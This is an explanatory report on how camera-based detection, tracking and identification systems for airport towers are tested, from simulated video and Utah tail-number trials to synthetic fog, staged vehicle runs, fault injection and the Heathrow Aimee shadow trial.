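For Houston, the team had 30 minutes of video from 14 cameras, with no radar record to check it against. They said this was unsuitable for training or validation, so they used video from three of the cameras as a demonstration. It showed that the software can process real video at six frames a second. The paper still concludes that the system could serve as the primary surveillance at small and medium airports, which is a strong claim given that no video from a real airport was scored.

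### Moving from simulated to real video

Later work by the same group did measure accuracy on real footage. *A computer vision framework to detect, track and identify objects* (Thai, 2023), a doctoral thesis by the lead author of Deep4Air, reports an average precision of about 97% across three airport datasets and a mean position error of 6 metres. Average precision fell to 85% on a public dataset of small aircraft in flight, with complex backgrounds and varied weather.

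*Vision-Based Dual-Mode Collision Risk-Warning for Aircraft Apron Monitoring* (Bingol, Al-Raweshidy and Banitsas, 2026) cites lower scores in its literature review. A system tested by Thai and colleagues scored 73.4% on video from Houston and 87.3% on video from Obihiro airport in Japan. These scores may rest on a stricter rule for matching boxes than the thesis used, so the two sources don't necessarily conflict. The matching rule is less likely to explain the 14-point gap between the two airports, because both scores come from the same study. Bingol and colleagues describe the system as sensitive to viewpoint and scene.

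The 2019 Norwegian study by Barrowclough and colleagues had real video from the start but no labels for it, and it reported no detection or tracking score. Its only measure resembling accuracy was how smoothly the colours matched where two camera views met. The only evidence on tracking came from the four controllers who tried it. They rated it somewhat useful or useful on a questionnaire, and some found the unsteady tracking boxes distracting. A later version steadied the boxes, but it's hard to say how good the tracking was without a score.

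Another Nanyang team, Ali, Pham and Alam, went back to simulation to study aircraft still in the air. *Enhancing Airside Monitoring* estimates their positions up to ten nautical miles from touchdown, using two simulated cameras beside a Changi runway. A detector finds the aircraft in each view, a small network for each camera converts the detector's bounding box into a common format, and a final network combines the results into a latitude and longitude. The team generated 25 landings, trained on 20 and tested on five.

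The main reported result, an average error of 0.2%, is nearly meaningless for a coordinate. Changi lies at about 104 degrees east, and 0.2% of that would be some 23 kilometres, so the coordinates must have been rescaled first. The errors in metres are more useful. They averaged 17 metres at two nautical miles from touchdown, 7 metres at four and 63 metres at eight, with some above 150 metres. Almost all the error was along the flight path, because a distant aircraft coming towards the camera hardly changes in appearance.

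These results are good, but every landing was by a Boeing 737, in clear weather, on the standard approach to one runway. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the box, and a Boeing 777 has nearly twice the wingspan of a 737, so the network could place a 777 much closer than it is. Ali and colleagues also used only moments when the detector had found the aircraft in at least one view, so complete misses don't count against the score. Twenty-five four-minute videos at 30 frames a second contain about 180,000 moments, and the study used about 124,000. Thinning of the data and failed detections could each account for some of the difference.

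### Reading tail numbers in Utah

Unlike the work described above, *Automated Image-based Aircraft Tracking and Record-keeping for Utah Airports* (Farhadmanesh, Rashidi and Marković, 2022) tested whether software can identify an aircraft from its image. The University of Utah researchers wanted to count traffic at airports without control towers, mainly for planning and budgets. A misidentified aircraft in their records would require a billing correction. The task is still close to what a tower needs, because the software had no radar or transponder data to use.

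The team held 29 recording sessions at five small airports, in all four seasons and in sun, cloud and snow. They put consumer cameras on tripods at the ends of the runway or beside the taxiways that join it. Students at the airport counted aircraft movements in person, so the reference record didn't depend on the cameras.

The cameras and software together counted 277 of 288 movements at the runway ends (96%) and 90 of 91 beside the taxiways (99%, although the report's table lists 95.8%).

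Per-frame scores were much lower. At the runway ends, the best detector fast enough for live video found departing aircraft in only 38% of frames. The system still counted 76 of 79 departures, so per-frame scores can underestimate or overestimate a system's performance.

To identify an aircraft, the software first finds the registration on the fuselage, partly by searching for the N that begins American registrations. A text-recognition network reads the characters in each frame, and a program then combines the readings from many frames and looks for a match in the FAA's aircraft register. *Image Processing and Machine Learning Techniques for Automated Detection of Planes*, an earlier report for the state's transport department (UDOT), lists seven subtasks, from motion detection to identification. If each subtask succeeded 95% of the time and failures were independent, all seven would succeed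 only about 70% of the time.

The actual results were in that region:

| Outcome | Cameras at runway ends | Cameras beside taxiways |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 64% | 80% |
| No number on the aircraft | 7% | 6% |
| Number too small, cluttered or unclear | 15% | 9% |
| Software error | 14% | 5% |

The system counted 96% of movements at the runway ends but identified only 64% of them. The closer cameras beside the taxiways did better because the aircraft were larger in the picture and moving more slowly. Excluding aircraft with missing or unreadable numbers, the software was right 82% of the time at the runway ends and 94% beside the taxiways. The report's text understates the software's share of the failures, attributing about 14% of the identification errors at the runway ends to it. The report's table shows that software errors affected 14% of all movements there, which is 39%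 of those that went unidentified.

For a tower, the biggest gap in these figures is that they don't separate wrong labels from missing ones. A controller can deal with a missing label by asking the pilot, but may not notice a wrong one. The register lookup helps complete a partly read number, but it could also turn a misread number into another aircraft's valid registration.

The movements also include many repeats by the same aircraft. There were 209 landings and only 79 departures at the runway ends, because the landings include touch-and-goes, in which a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. One training aircraft can do this many times in an afternoon, and if its number is unreadable, the system will fail to identify it every time. The percentages are therefore based on fewer aircraft than movements.

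In a companion paper, *General Aviation Aircraft Identification at Non-Towered Airports*, Farhadmanesh, Rashidi and Markovic (2022) acknowledge that reading the tail number isn't enough when something obscures it. The main report proposes adding transponder data. This would increase the share of aircraft identified, but the camera would no longer be an independent check on the transponder.

### Clouds, crossings and a simulated collision

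Software now finds large aircraft in daylight fairly well, and work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the errors that follow. One of these is unwanted highlighting, where the software puts a box around something that doesn't matter. *Effectiveness of Knowledge Models for Visual Object Detection* (Inoue, Brown and Kanno, 2025) studied this error with a test camera system at Sendai airport in Japan.

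Between about ten and two nautical miles out, an approaching aircraft is only a dot, with no shape for a neural network to recognise. The Japanese system instead looks for edges and for small groups of pixels that change from one frame to the next. Within two nautical miles, the researchers could separate aircraft from clouds by adjusting the sensitivity. Farther out, any setting sensitive enough to find the aircraft also drew boxes around clouds.

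Controllers can tell such dots apart because they know where traffic comes from and how it moves. The researchers turned this knowledge into six rules, covering where the object first appears, whether it persists, its path, its size, and its speed and direction across the picture. They applied the rules to ten cases in which the plain method had followed clouds. The rules removed the problem in six cases. In three others, the software boxed a cloud briefly and then dropped it. In the last, an Embraer 190 passed close to a cloud, and the software merged the two and went on treating the aircraft as cloud.

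That failure matters more than one case in ten normally would, because a filter meant to remove false alarms caused a miss. The filter's rules describe a normal approach, and a pilot lined up with the wrong runway breaks several of them at once, so the filter might remove the box from the aircraft the controller most needs to notice. The score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in ordinary traffic, because Inoue and colleagues picked cases where the old method had failed, all on approach to the same runway. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, six successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the success rate.

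The same institute also worked on a steerable camera that follows one aircraft. The controller picks a flight from the surveillance list, the camera turns to its radar or transponder position, and image recognition then keeps the aircraft in the centre. Inoue, Brown and Yamada (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Automatic Object Tracking by Using Posture Recognition*, describe how tracking fails when two aircraft cross. The network detects an aircraft in each frame but cannot match it to the aircraft in earlier frames. In one recorded example, two aircraft took about 12 seconds to cross, detection of the right one became unsteady for about a second, and the camera started following the other.

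The team had tried choosing whichever aircraft best continued the earlier movement. This failed at taxiing speed because the boxes wobbled by more than the aircraft moved. Their new method recognises the nose, fuselage, wings, tail and fin, works out which way the aircraft is pointing, and follows the tip of the fin instead of the centre of the box. They trained it on about 20,000 annotations from daytime images. In preliminary tests on Sendai video, it kept following the right aircraft where the old method would have switched to another, but Inoue and colleagues give no success rate. They also expect trouble when several aircraft queue on a taxiway facing the same way, which is common at a busy airport.

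The 2026 study by Bingol and colleagues at Brunel University of London is about collisions on the apron. Its headline result, a tracking accuracy (MOTA) of 92.77%, comes from a Microsoft Flight Simulator scene based on a 2018 accident in Istanbul, in which the wing of a taxiing airliner struck the tail of a parked one. The 35-second scene contains two aircraft. The researchers labelled 997 frames by hand, giving 1,991 aircraft outlines, and compared four trackers given the same detections.

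The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the errors. A MOTA of 92.77% on 1,991 outlines means 144 errors. Recall was 93.27%, so 134 of these were misses, and the other ten were one identity switch and nine false boxes. MOTA doesn't show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive. If they all fell on one aircraft in consecutive frames, it would have gone undetected for almost five seconds, about the look-ahead time of the system's collision warning.

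The Hong Kong part of the study uses publicly available video of the airport's apron. The video had no labels and showed no incident, and the researchers judged by eye that the software followed the aircraft steadily and raised no warning. This is a useful check for gross failure, but one clip without an incident can't establish a false-alarm rate. All of the material shows good visibility. The distances that trigger the close-range warning are set in pixels, and Bingol and colleagues note that they may need resetting for another camera position.

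### Test frames that resemble the training frames

A test on recorded video is fair only if the software hasn't effectively seen the answers during training. The simplest way to break this rule is to pool all the frames from a video and split them at random. If 80% go to training and 20% to testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one training frame right beside them, a thirtieth of a second away in ordinary video, with the same aircraft in almost the same place. This overlap, which engineers call leakage, could let a network score well by remembering the scene.

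The studies here mostly avoided that mistake, but subtler forms of it remain. *Deep4Air* used separate videos for testing, but they came from the same simulator, virtual tower and seven conditions. Ali and colleagues split their data by whole landings, but the five test landings had the same aircraft type, runway and weather as the other 20. Such tests show that the software works on more video of a similar kind, but not that it will work next winter or with a replacement camera.

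Developers can also cause leakage without training a network on the test video, because keeping the changes that work on that video can raise the score. The Utah team processed the video after each session, improved the software and camera positions by trial and error, and used the same recordings to find the best set-up and to evaluate the system. Their text-recognition network, however, had learned from millions of artificial images of words, so it can't have memorised local registrations.

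Bingol and colleagues were stricter about keeping test data separate. They trained nothing on their simulated collision and left every tracker on its default settings, so tuning on the test video did not inflate their score, but the score comes from a single event. A good test needs a large amount of video that was not used in development. The simplest way to get it is to freeze the software, record for several more weeks, and score the new video once.

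### What recorded video leaves out

Rare aircraft types are mostly missing from the recordings. If a type makes one movement in 1,000, a recording of 500 movements has a 61% chance of missing it. The ten Sendai cases involved four types of airliner, and the Changi landings involved only one. The Utah recordings had the widest mix, from small propeller aircraft to business jets, but the airports there are very different from a large hub.

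Tests on recorded video also leave out the controller. They can show that a box jumped to the wrong aircraft, but not whether a controller would have noticed. Nobody can ask the pilot for a position report or hold an aircraft short of the runway, so the tests measure the software's errors but not their consequences in a tower or how controllers would correct them.

The most common misreading is to take a detection score for an identification score. Thai's thesis has "detect, track and identify" in its title, but the 97% in its abstract is for detection, and the abstract gives no figure for identification. Deep4Air displays call signs on the screen, and a hurried buyer could easily take the 99.8% in its abstract as a score for them. Neither that paper nor the Utah report includes a score for recognizing aircraft type from the image, although the Utah system can look up the type once it has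 the registration.

### A test at a new airport

Comparing systems is difficult because almost every team uses its own video. The review by Bingol and colleagues cites two networks built on the YOLOv7 detector. One scored 93.5% on its airport dataset and the other 71.6% on a different one. Nobody can tell from these figures which network is better, because the second dataset may be harder.

Public datasets would help, and a few exist. *General Aviation Aircraft and Registration Number Labeled Image Dataset* (Farhadmanesh, 2021) provides images taken from runway ends, with the aircraft and their registrations marked. Bingol and colleagues promised to release the labels for their simulated collision. Neither dataset resembles the panorama from a tower at a large airport, and such footage is hard to publish because of the same privacy problem that led to Deep4Air's use of a simulator.

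A stronger test is to run the software at an airport that contributed nothing to its training. The background, camera height, light and mix of aircraft all change at once, so a network that has learned what one airfield looks like will do badly. With video from several airports, researchers can train on all but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until each has had its turn. The spread of the scores then gives an idea of what to expect at the next airport. If *k* airports have an average score *m* and a standard deviation *s*, a 95% range for a new one is roughly:

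m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here *t* is a standard statistical factor that shrinks as *k* grows, and is 2.78 for five airports. Suppose five airports scored 97%, 96%, 94%, 93% and 85%. The average is 93% and the standard deviation is 4.7 points, so the range extends down to about 79%. This assumes that the airports are a fair sample and that the scores are roughly bell-shaped, and five airports are too few to be certain of either. Still, reporting that a new airport might score as low as 79% is much more informative than reporting the 93% average alone.

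Some of the work of moving a system to another airport has become easier. Aligning the cameras with a map used to take several person-days and often a site visit, but Barrowclough and colleagues cut this to minutes with an interactive program. Ali and colleagues designed their system so that a new camera requires retraining only one small network, although they didn't test this at another airport. Neither improvement helps if the detector's training data lacked snow or a particular type of aircraft.

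An airport buying a system may care only about performance at its own site, where the supplier will adjust the software, so the final test should use local video recorded after that adjustment. The score before any adjustment is also useful. If it is much lower than the score afterwards, the software depends heavily on local examples, and the airport should expect to repeat the test whenever it builds a taxiway, moves a camera or receives a new type of aircraft.

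## Tests of bad weather, faults and unfamiliar aircraft

Weeks of ordinary traffic may include no thick fog, no broken camera and no visiting military aircraft. Testers therefore have to produce such cases themselves, for example by degrading clear video with software, driving a truck onto a closed runway or unplugging a camera. This gives them plenty of hard cases, but the results are useful only if those cases resemble real ones.

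### Rain, fog and faults added to Houston video

In *Airside Surveillance by Computer Vision in Low-Visibility and Low-Fidelity Environment*, Thai, Alam and Lilith (2023) added synthetic rain, fog and technical faults to an hour of video from six cameras at Houston's digital tower, because real low-visibility video is hard to get. Their software tracked aircraft with an accuracy of 0.91 on clean video, 0.79 on "low-fidelity" video with technical faults, and 0.74 in low visibility.

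The team took one image per second from each camera, drew boxes around the aircraft by hand, and discarded images with no moving aircraft, which left 3,725. They trained on the first half of the video and tested on the second, so the training and test images come from the same cameras, season and time of day.

To imitate faults, they blurred, pixelated or heavily compressed the images. To imitate bad weather, they added rain streaks, halved the brightness and blended the result with an image of fog:

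I = α × R + (1 − α) × F

Here *R* is the rainy image, *F* is the fog and α is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α for distant parts of the scene makes them foggier. Each kind of damage came in three levels.

The detector, AirNet from the Deep4Air project, was trained only on clean images. A Kalman filter then followed each aircraft, estimating its position, speed and acceleration to predict where it would be in the next frame. If the detector found the aircraft near the predicted position, the filter corrected its estimate. Otherwise, it continued with the prediction.

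The software handles faults differently from weather. It compares each frame with a template made from earlier clean frames and marks the frame as corrupted if the difference is too large. It keeps the corrupted frame but makes new tracks harder to start and stops ending old ones. This can keep existing tracks going through a few seconds of corrupted video, but a vehicle that enters the runway during that time is less likely to get a track. A frozen picture of an empty runway would match the template, so this check probably couldn't detect a freeze.

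For rain and fog, the software brightens each image, makes a darker and a lighter copy, and averages the two. This made a large difference to how many aircraft the detector found at a confidence cut-off of 0.5:

| Synthetic rain and fog | Detector recall, original image | Detector recall, enhanced image | Tracking accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not applicable | 0.917 |
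| Level 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.825 |
| Level 2 | 61% | 81% | 0.741 |
| Level 3 | 24% | 59% | 0.522 |

The 0.74 in the abstract is therefore the score at the middle level, and the worst score was 0.52. For faults, the abstract gives the lowest of three scores. Accuracy was 0.79 with faults in one-second bursts and 0.85 with four-second bursts, and Thai and colleagues don't explain why longer bursts lowered accuracy less.

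The accuracy figure also makes the drop look smaller than it is. It is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, misses and false boxes. Out of every 100 aircraft positions, the system missed about 7 on clean video, 22 at the middle level of bad weather and 43 at the worst. Between clean video and the middle level, misses, which can lead to a false "clear", tripled while accuracy fell by about a fifth.

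Some of the misses come from a filter that removes any object whose diagonal, estimated from wingspan and length, is under 100 feet. This reduces false alarms at an airport full of airliners. But a Cessna 172 has a diagonal of about 45 feet and an F-16 fighter about 60, so the filter would remove both, along with any truck.

The study is good evidence that this software performs much worse in bad weather and that enhancement recovers part of the loss. An airport can't use it to predict how the system would perform in a given fog, because the three levels don't correspond to any measured visibility.

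### How each condition does its damage

*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of camera systems for railways, divides bad weather into two groups. Rain, snow and hail make the picture flicker and hide parts of it, while fog and haze mainly reduce contrast. At night, fog also scatters light back into the camera, and moisture can condense on the lens. Traffic and unusual aircraft cause other problems. A system may also fail to identify aircraft in conditions that barely affect its ability to detect them.

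| Condition | Detection | Tracking | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant aircraft fade out first | Long gaps, during which predictions drift | Letters and paint become unreadable early |
| Low cloud at tower height only | Tower cameras see nothing; low cameras may be unaffected | Tracks end where the low cameras' coverage ends | Fewer views from which to read a registration |
| Rain on the lens | Drops blur or hide patches of the picture | Tracks break as aircraft pass behind a drop | Drops distort the letters |
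| Night | Unlit objects disappear | Lights of neighbouring aircraft merge | Most colours and letters disappear |
| Glare | Sun or floodlights wash out part of the view | Breaks recur at the same place and hour | Reflections hide markings |
| Snow | Flakes cause false boxes; white aircraft blend into the ground | Blowing snow starts false tracks | Snow covers markings |
| Occlusion | A hidden aircraft gets no box | Two tracks may swap when aircraft reappear | Only part of the registration shows |
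| Distance | The aircraft fills only a few pixels | The box wobbles by more than the aircraft moves | Type and letters are too small to make out |
| Crowded apron | Overlapping aircraft may share one box | Tracks jump between neighbours | The nearest transponder may belong to another aircraft |
| New livery | Usually little effect | Little effect unless the tracker compares colours | Software may guess the wrong airline |
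| Military or rare type | An odd shape may score below the cut-off | Wrong assumptions about size distort the position | The type may be missing from the list, and the transponder may be off |
| Vehicle | Small, and a size filter may remove it | It stops and turns unlike an aircraft | It has no flight plan and often no transponder |

Conditions can also combine to cause a failure. Thai and colleagues traced one that tests of occlusion, camera seams or fog alone would not have produced. An aircraft on the runway, tracked as number 52, passed behind number 45. The filter predicted its path, but the lens made the runway look curved, so the predicted path left the runway. Number 45 then crossed from one camera's view to the next, where the brightness differed, and in the poor visibility the detector reported it as two aircraft. The tracker matched one of these detections to number 52, which pulled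 the prediction further off course. When the real number 52 reappeared, it was so far from the predicted position that the tracker gave it a new number.

### Cameras on the tower and cameras by the runway

The usual model of fog, known as Koschmieder's law, gives the share of an object's contrast that survives at distance *d* when the visibility is *V*:

t = e^(−3d/V)

In fog, the contrast between an aircraft and its background falls with distance as exp(−3 × distance / visibility). The 3 comes from a common definition of visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If visibility is 600 metres, a camera 200 metres from a runway exit keeps 37% of the contrast, while a tower camera 1,500 metres away keeps about 0.06%. An ordinary video image has 256 levels of brightness, so at 1,500 metres the aircraft differs from the fog by much less than one level, and enhancing the image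 cannot recover it.

The effect of low cloud and fog on a camera depends on the camera's height. Vision Systems Design's *Trials conducted in UK on AI platform* (2019) reports that low cloud can engulf Heathrow's 87-metre tower. Cameras on short masts may then have a clear view beneath the cloud, and the magazine Airways reports that NATS placed 20 cameras on the airfield for this reason. In shallow ground fog, low cameras show only white, while a tower camera may show tail fins above the fog.

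Low cameras also collect more spray and dirt, and parked aircraft block their view more often, while a tall mast sways in the wind. Using both low and mast-mounted cameras lets a system cover more kinds of weather, but deep, thick fog may block the view of both groups. Testers should therefore score each group separately in each kind of weather, then score the whole system with one group disconnected. They also need a visibility reading near each camera, since a single reading for the airport can miss a fog bank at one end of the runway. Such local readings are hard to automate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *An intelligent hybrid machine learning framework for low-visibility reconstruction for airport transportation*, note that current methods respond slowly to sudden local fog and often raise false alarms. Their method combines fog estimates from video with weather observations.

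EASA recommends checking the picture at dawn, in daylight, at dusk and in darkness. It also recommends checking different parts of the view at the same moment, because one end of the airfield may face a low sun while the other is in shade.

### Staged runs with vehicles and towed aircraft

In a staged run, testers put a known object in a known place. They might close a runway at night, drive a truck to twenty surveyed points and record whether the system treats the runway as occupied each time. They can also have an airliner towed to a runway exit and stopped with its tail five metres, and then ten, short of the point where it would be clear of the runway. This tests the runway-clear report at the distances where it is most likely to be wrong, using the real cameras with any dirt that is on them.

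EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, has each operator specify which kinds of object the system should track and in which areas. Testers can start with that list when choosing test objects. A yellow airport truck with a flashing beacon is the easiest vehicle to find, so testers should also use a dark van with its lights off. At least one vehicle should stand still for an hour, because software such as the Norwegian system could overlook a stationary object.

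The results are believable if an accurate satellite receiver records the vehicle's position and the vision system has no access to that record. Some runs should have no vehicle, so that reviewers can't assume there is something to find. The testers should also publish every run, including those that went wrong. The main weakness is that one night yields perhaps a few dozen runs, all in the same weather, and testers have to wait for fog.

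### Synthetic fog and simulated scenes

Developers can also use Koschmieder's law to add fog to images. Software multiplies the brightness of each pixel by *t* and adds the colour of the fog in proportion to 1 − *t*. The Houston study used the same kind of blend, but here *t* depends on a distance and a visibility in metres. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone-detection cameras, varies the fog this way with a single number. It also checks whether training on foggy images makes the detector worse under a clear sky, which any developer who retrains for fog should do.

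An airport could use the method to find the visibility at which recall drops below the level it needs. That requires scores at the cut-off the tower will use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that studies of bad weather usually report average precision instead, and that real test sets are small. One it describes, Foggy Driving, has 101 images.

Synthetic fog is often an easier test than real fog. It is usually uniform, with no drops on the lens and no glow around the lights. Developers also add it to clean images, so enhancement software can recover faint details that a real camera would have lost to noise and compression. Training and testing with the same fog generator makes the problem worse, because the network may learn patterns specific to that generator.

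Testers can check whether synthetic fog affects the software as real fog does by comparing the two on a few foggy mornings. They measure the visibility and score the software on that morning's video, then score it on clear video from the same camera with synthetic fog of the same visibility added. If the scores agree on several mornings, synthetic fog is a reasonable way to test the software at visibilities between those measured. Without this check, synthetic fog is useful mainly for comparing two versions of the software.

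Research on image enhancement is mixed. In *Research on Airport Target Recognition under Low-Visibility Condition Based on Transfer Learning*, a network recognised more than 90% of clear airport images, but some of its scores fell below 10% in low visibility. Removing the fog with image processing raised those scores considerably. However, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites comparisons in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than enhancing the images first. The findings are compatible if enhancement mostly helps networks trained only on clear images, as in Houston. An airport should ask how a detector trained on foggy images scores before accepting enhancement as the solution.

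Simulation goes further by generating the entire image. *SimD3* (2026), a set of artificial images for drone detection, uses a game engine to produce fog and snow and adds birds that the software might mistake for drones. The same approach could show an aircraft type on the runway of an airport it has never visited. Testers can judge the realism by rebuilding a few recorded landings in the simulator and comparing the software's scores on the real and artificial versions. They should expect a gap like the one between Deep4Air's scores in simulation and later scores on real video.

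### Frozen, late and misaligned pictures

Faults are easier to stage than weather because a tester can cause them on demand. The FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024), written for small American airports with one runway, describes a test of each built-in monitor. The tester injects a fault that would mislead the controller, while the network carries its heaviest expected traffic, and the alarm must come within one second. In another test, a person must switch to backup equipment by hand within 30 seconds, without knowing beforehand when the fault will come or what it will be. The lack of warning makes the result more believable, since people respond faster to a fault they are waiting for.

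To measure delay, the tester puts one clock in front of the airport camera and a synchronised clock beside the controller's screen, then photographs the screen and the second clock together. The delay is the difference between the two times shown. The FAA's limit is one second, while Thai and colleagues cite a limit of half a second recommended in earlier research. The tester samples 1% of the images over at least five minutes, which is 75 images at 25 frames a second. If one frame in 100 were late, the sample would have a 47% chance of including no late frames. Measuring every frame for a whole busy day would be better.

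These tests cover the picture more than the software that interprets it. The FAA treats drawing boxes around objects and tracking them as optional, and its tests of how far a controller can see use black shapes on a white background in clear daylight. The developer of a system that reports when a runway is clear would have to add a requirement, for example that the system withholds the report whenever video from a camera it needs is frozen or delayed. The test should include video that freezes while showing an empty runway at night.

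A misaligned camera can do as much harm as a frozen one. If a camera 30 metres up tilts by a tenth of a degree, the computed position of an aircraft a kilometre away shifts by about 60 metres. The picture would look normal to a controller, but the software could place a landed aircraft on the taxiway while it was still on the runway. Turning the camera sideways by the same amount shifts the position by less than two metres, so testing only sideways errors will make the system seem more tolerant of misalignment than it is.

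Passenger Terminal Today's *Liverpool Airport assesses CCTV operations* describes a three-month trial in 2026 of software that monitors the condition of security cameras. Every day, the software checked whether each camera was connected, whether it still pointed the same way as in a reference image, and whether dirt or an obstruction blocked the view. The airport then extended the software to all its cameras. The article doesn't report how many faults the software found or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm.

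If wind shifts a camera, the system needs to stop using positions from that camera within seconds, so a daily check is too slow for a runway. The system can detect the shift by tracking fixed landmarks, such as runway lights and the corners of buildings, which all move together in the image when the camera moves. If the distant landmarks fade, fog has arrived, and the system can stop reporting on parts of the airfield that are no longer visible. Gradual damage, such as dirt building up on a lens, is harder to detect because a template that updates itself can slowly incorporate it. EASA recommends regular maintenance checks where wear could make the system lose part of the picture. To test a monitor, engineers can smear a lens or tilt a camera by small, increasing amounts and record when the alarm goes off. They should also run the monitor for several weeks and count false alarms.

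An attacker could produce some of the same effects deliberately, for instance by replacing the live feed with an old recording of an empty runway. Testers can replay such a recording to check that the system rejects it, which it should be able to do if every frame carries a digital signature and a time stamp. An attacker could also put a printed pattern on a vehicle to confuse the neural network. Trying a few random stickers that fail to fool the software proves very little. In a convincing test, testers acting as attackers have full knowledge of the network, search for the most damaging pattern, and then film it from the real camera at a realistic distance.

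### Recognising the unfamiliar

A neural network that has learned a fixed list of classes will fit most things it sees into one of them, sometimes with a high confidence score. An unusual military aircraft may come out as a business jet with a score of 0.95. Developers can add a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. In one common method, they take the list of numbers that an inner layer of the network produces for each image, which engineers call its features, and measure how far a new image lies from the training images:

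D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list over the training images, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. A difference from the average increases *D* more in a direction where the training images hardly vary. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the system treats the object as unfamiliar.

The developer has to choose a threshold that doesn't give controllers too many false alerts about familiar aircraft. To measure how many unfamiliar aircraft the check catches, testers can remove a type from the training data, retrain the network, and show it that type. The result is believable only if the type was absent from all the network's training, including any earlier training on public images. The test also needs unfamiliar types that resemble familiar ones, because a helicopter is easy to tell from an airliner but a new regional jet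 may look almost exactly like an old one.

Such a check usually examines only what the detector has already boxed, so it can't catch a strange vehicle that the detector misses. Running the check on the full picture would probably reveal fog or snow, but not a small truck, which changes too few pixels. A better way to protect a runway is to compare its surface with pictures of it empty and flag any difference, whatever caused it. Shadows, puddles and snow will cause false alarms, so this method needs its own tests in each kind of weather.

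The software may follow an aircraft in new paint well, so an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily an error. For such an input, the software might sensibly leave the name off a label until another source confirms it, or withhold a runway-clear report and let the controller use the ordinary procedure.

### From a list of errors to a repair

A development team learns more from examining the errors in these tests one by one than from the overall score. The team starts by sampling the errors. If a month of testing produced 900 errors in clear daylight and 30 in fog, reviewers could examine all 30 and a random 100 of the 900, counting each of those 100 as nine errors. The system's log includes false alarms but not misses, so finding misses requires independent ground truth or people watching randomly chosen stretches of video.

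Next, the reviewers assign each error to the first processing step that went wrong (the camera, detection, tracking, identification or the final report) and note the conditions at the time. They look for the first failure because a wrong label may result from a tracking error ten seconds earlier. To confirm the assignment, engineers can correct that step's output by hand, rerun the rest of the software and check whether the error disappears.

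The team then ranks the errors first by the worst result each could plausibly have and second by how often each occurs, so one false "clear" ranks above 500 missing labels. If the team ranked by frequency alone, engineers would work first on common but harmless errors, such as boxes drawn around clouds.

To find the cause of a failure, engineers replay the case and change one thing at a time, such as the brightness, the frame rate or the confidence cut-off. After the repair, they run the old cases again to check that it works and that nothing else has broken, but they have to use fresh recordings to calculate the new score. A team that studies all its recordings of rare weather, such as fog, will have none left for the final test, so it should set some aside at the start.

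### Two A320s behind a parked 777

In an invented example of the procedure, flights 241 and 214 are A320s from the same airline, in the same paint. They taxi one behind the other at 8 metres a second. A parked Boeing 777 hides 120 metres of the taxiway from a low camera, so only the tips of their identical fins show above it.

Flight 241 goes behind the 777 first and stops there, out of sight. Flight 214 follows 20 seconds later and stops behind it. The tracker predicts the positions of hidden aircraft as if they had kept their speed. Flight 241 then moves off, and its nose emerges 36 seconds after it disappeared. At that moment, the predicted position for 241 is 168 metres farther along the taxiway than the emerging aircraft, and the one for 214 is only 8 metres farther along. The tracker chooses the nearer prediction and labels the aircraft "214". When the real 214 appears, the software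 searches for an A320 of this airline that has no track, finds 241 on its list, and uses that name. The two labels are now swapped, although both boxes fit the aircraft perfectly.

Suppose the two aircraft then go to different holding points. The controller sees "214" at the first one and clears flight 214 to enter the runway. The pilot of the real 214, waiting at the second, hears the correct call sign and enters the runway from there.

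A reviewer finds the swapped labels by comparing them with registrations read at the gate. Detection worked whenever the aircraft were visible, so tracking was the first step to fail. The error occurred in clear weather, during an occlusion, and involved two aircraft of the same type and airline. The team ranks it near the top even though it has happened only once in the sample. When an engineer enters the correct match by hand, both labels stay right, which confirms that the fault is in tracking. Replaying the case with other speeds shows that the cause is the assumption that hidden aircraft keep moving.

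It helps if the tracker allows for the possibility that a hidden aircraft has stopped, but the camera still can't distinguish between two identical aircraft when one reappears. The team therefore adds a rule that if either of two hidden aircraft could be the one that reappears, the software shows the box without a name until a readable registration or a new transponder match identifies the aircraft.

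For the retest, the team records more aircraft passing behind parked ones, using several cameras on different days, and stages a few more passes with towed aircraft. It counts wrong names and missing names separately. Wrong names should become rarer and missing names more common, and controllers will have to say how many missing names they can tolerate.

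## Trials alongside live airport traffic

In a live trial, the software has to handle any traffic, weather and faults that occur, in real time. Most developers start in shadow mode, where controllers don't use the output, so mistakes harm nobody. The best-known trial of this kind, at London Heathrow, covered reports that the runway was clear.

### Heathrow's tower in the cloud

NATS announced the trial in January 2019 to address the low cloud that sometimes surrounds Heathrow's 87-metre control tower. When it does, controllers rely on radar to tell whether a landed aircraft has left the runway, and they leave extra time between landings. NATS said this reduced landing capacity by 20% and believed that cameras and software could recover all of it. A 20% loss of capacity means 25% more time between landings, for example about 112 seconds instead of 90.

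NATS fed video from 20 ultra-high-definition cameras on the airfield into Aimee, a software platform from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies. Avionics International mentions another 18 cameras on the tower, which would presumably lose their view when the controllers did. Aimee uses image segmentation, in which a neural network marks the pixels that belong to an aircraft instead of drawing a rectangle around it. The resulting outline can show where the tail is, which helps determine whether the whole aircraft has left the protected strip around the runway. Once it has, the software alerts the controller, who decides whether to clear the next aircraft to land.

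NATS described the trial as non-operational. From January until March 2019, Aimee was to "study the behaviour" of more than 50,000 arriving aircraft. At 650 arrivals a day, 50,000 arrivals take about 11 weeks, so the plan covered nearly every landing for most of one winter. NATS would then present the findings to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, and hoped to put the tool into service that year.

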